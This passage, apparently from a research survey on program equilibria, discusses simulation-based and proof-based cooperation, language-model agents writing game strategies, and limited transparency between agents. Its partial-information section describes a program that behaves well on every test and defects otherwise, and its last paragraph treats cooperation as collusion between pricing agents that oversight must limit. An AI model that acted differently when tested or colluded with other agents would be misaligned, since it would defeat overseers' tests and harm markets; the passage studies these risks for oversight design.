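*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many rounds to simulate, and every simulation starts from an earlier round, so the process must end. The programs can then respond to the whole simulated history, and they can support any feasible payoffs strictly above the minmax values. Simulation-based programs that lack a shared sequence cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. However, for small ε, the expected running time with a shared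 sequence is infinite unless the designer modifies the programs.

Programs can also reason about an opponent's code instead of running it. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A theorem of mathematical logic implies that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Such proofs may be impossible to find when the opponent is a large neural network, whereas simulating the network only requires permission to run it.

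Language models can already write programs for such games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submitted Python strategies that took the opponent's code as input, and some of these strategies analysed that code and adapted to it.

Deployed agents will usually know much less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this with programs that receive only partial information about their opponent. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the possible outcomes are the same as in the original one-shot game, at least for equilibria without randomised choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, a player could use a program that behaves well on every test and defects otherwise. Tests can deter this only if the program cannot tell them apart from real use.

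Duclaux and colleagues found in prisoner's dilemma experiments that greater transparency increased both the cooperation that programs could sustain in equilibrium and the cooperation that simulated evolution selected. Because mutual cooperation stands for collusion in these experiments, they conclude that designers of oversight should control how much agents can learn about each other. For example, designers could let a competition authority see the code of two pricing agents without letting the agents see each other's.
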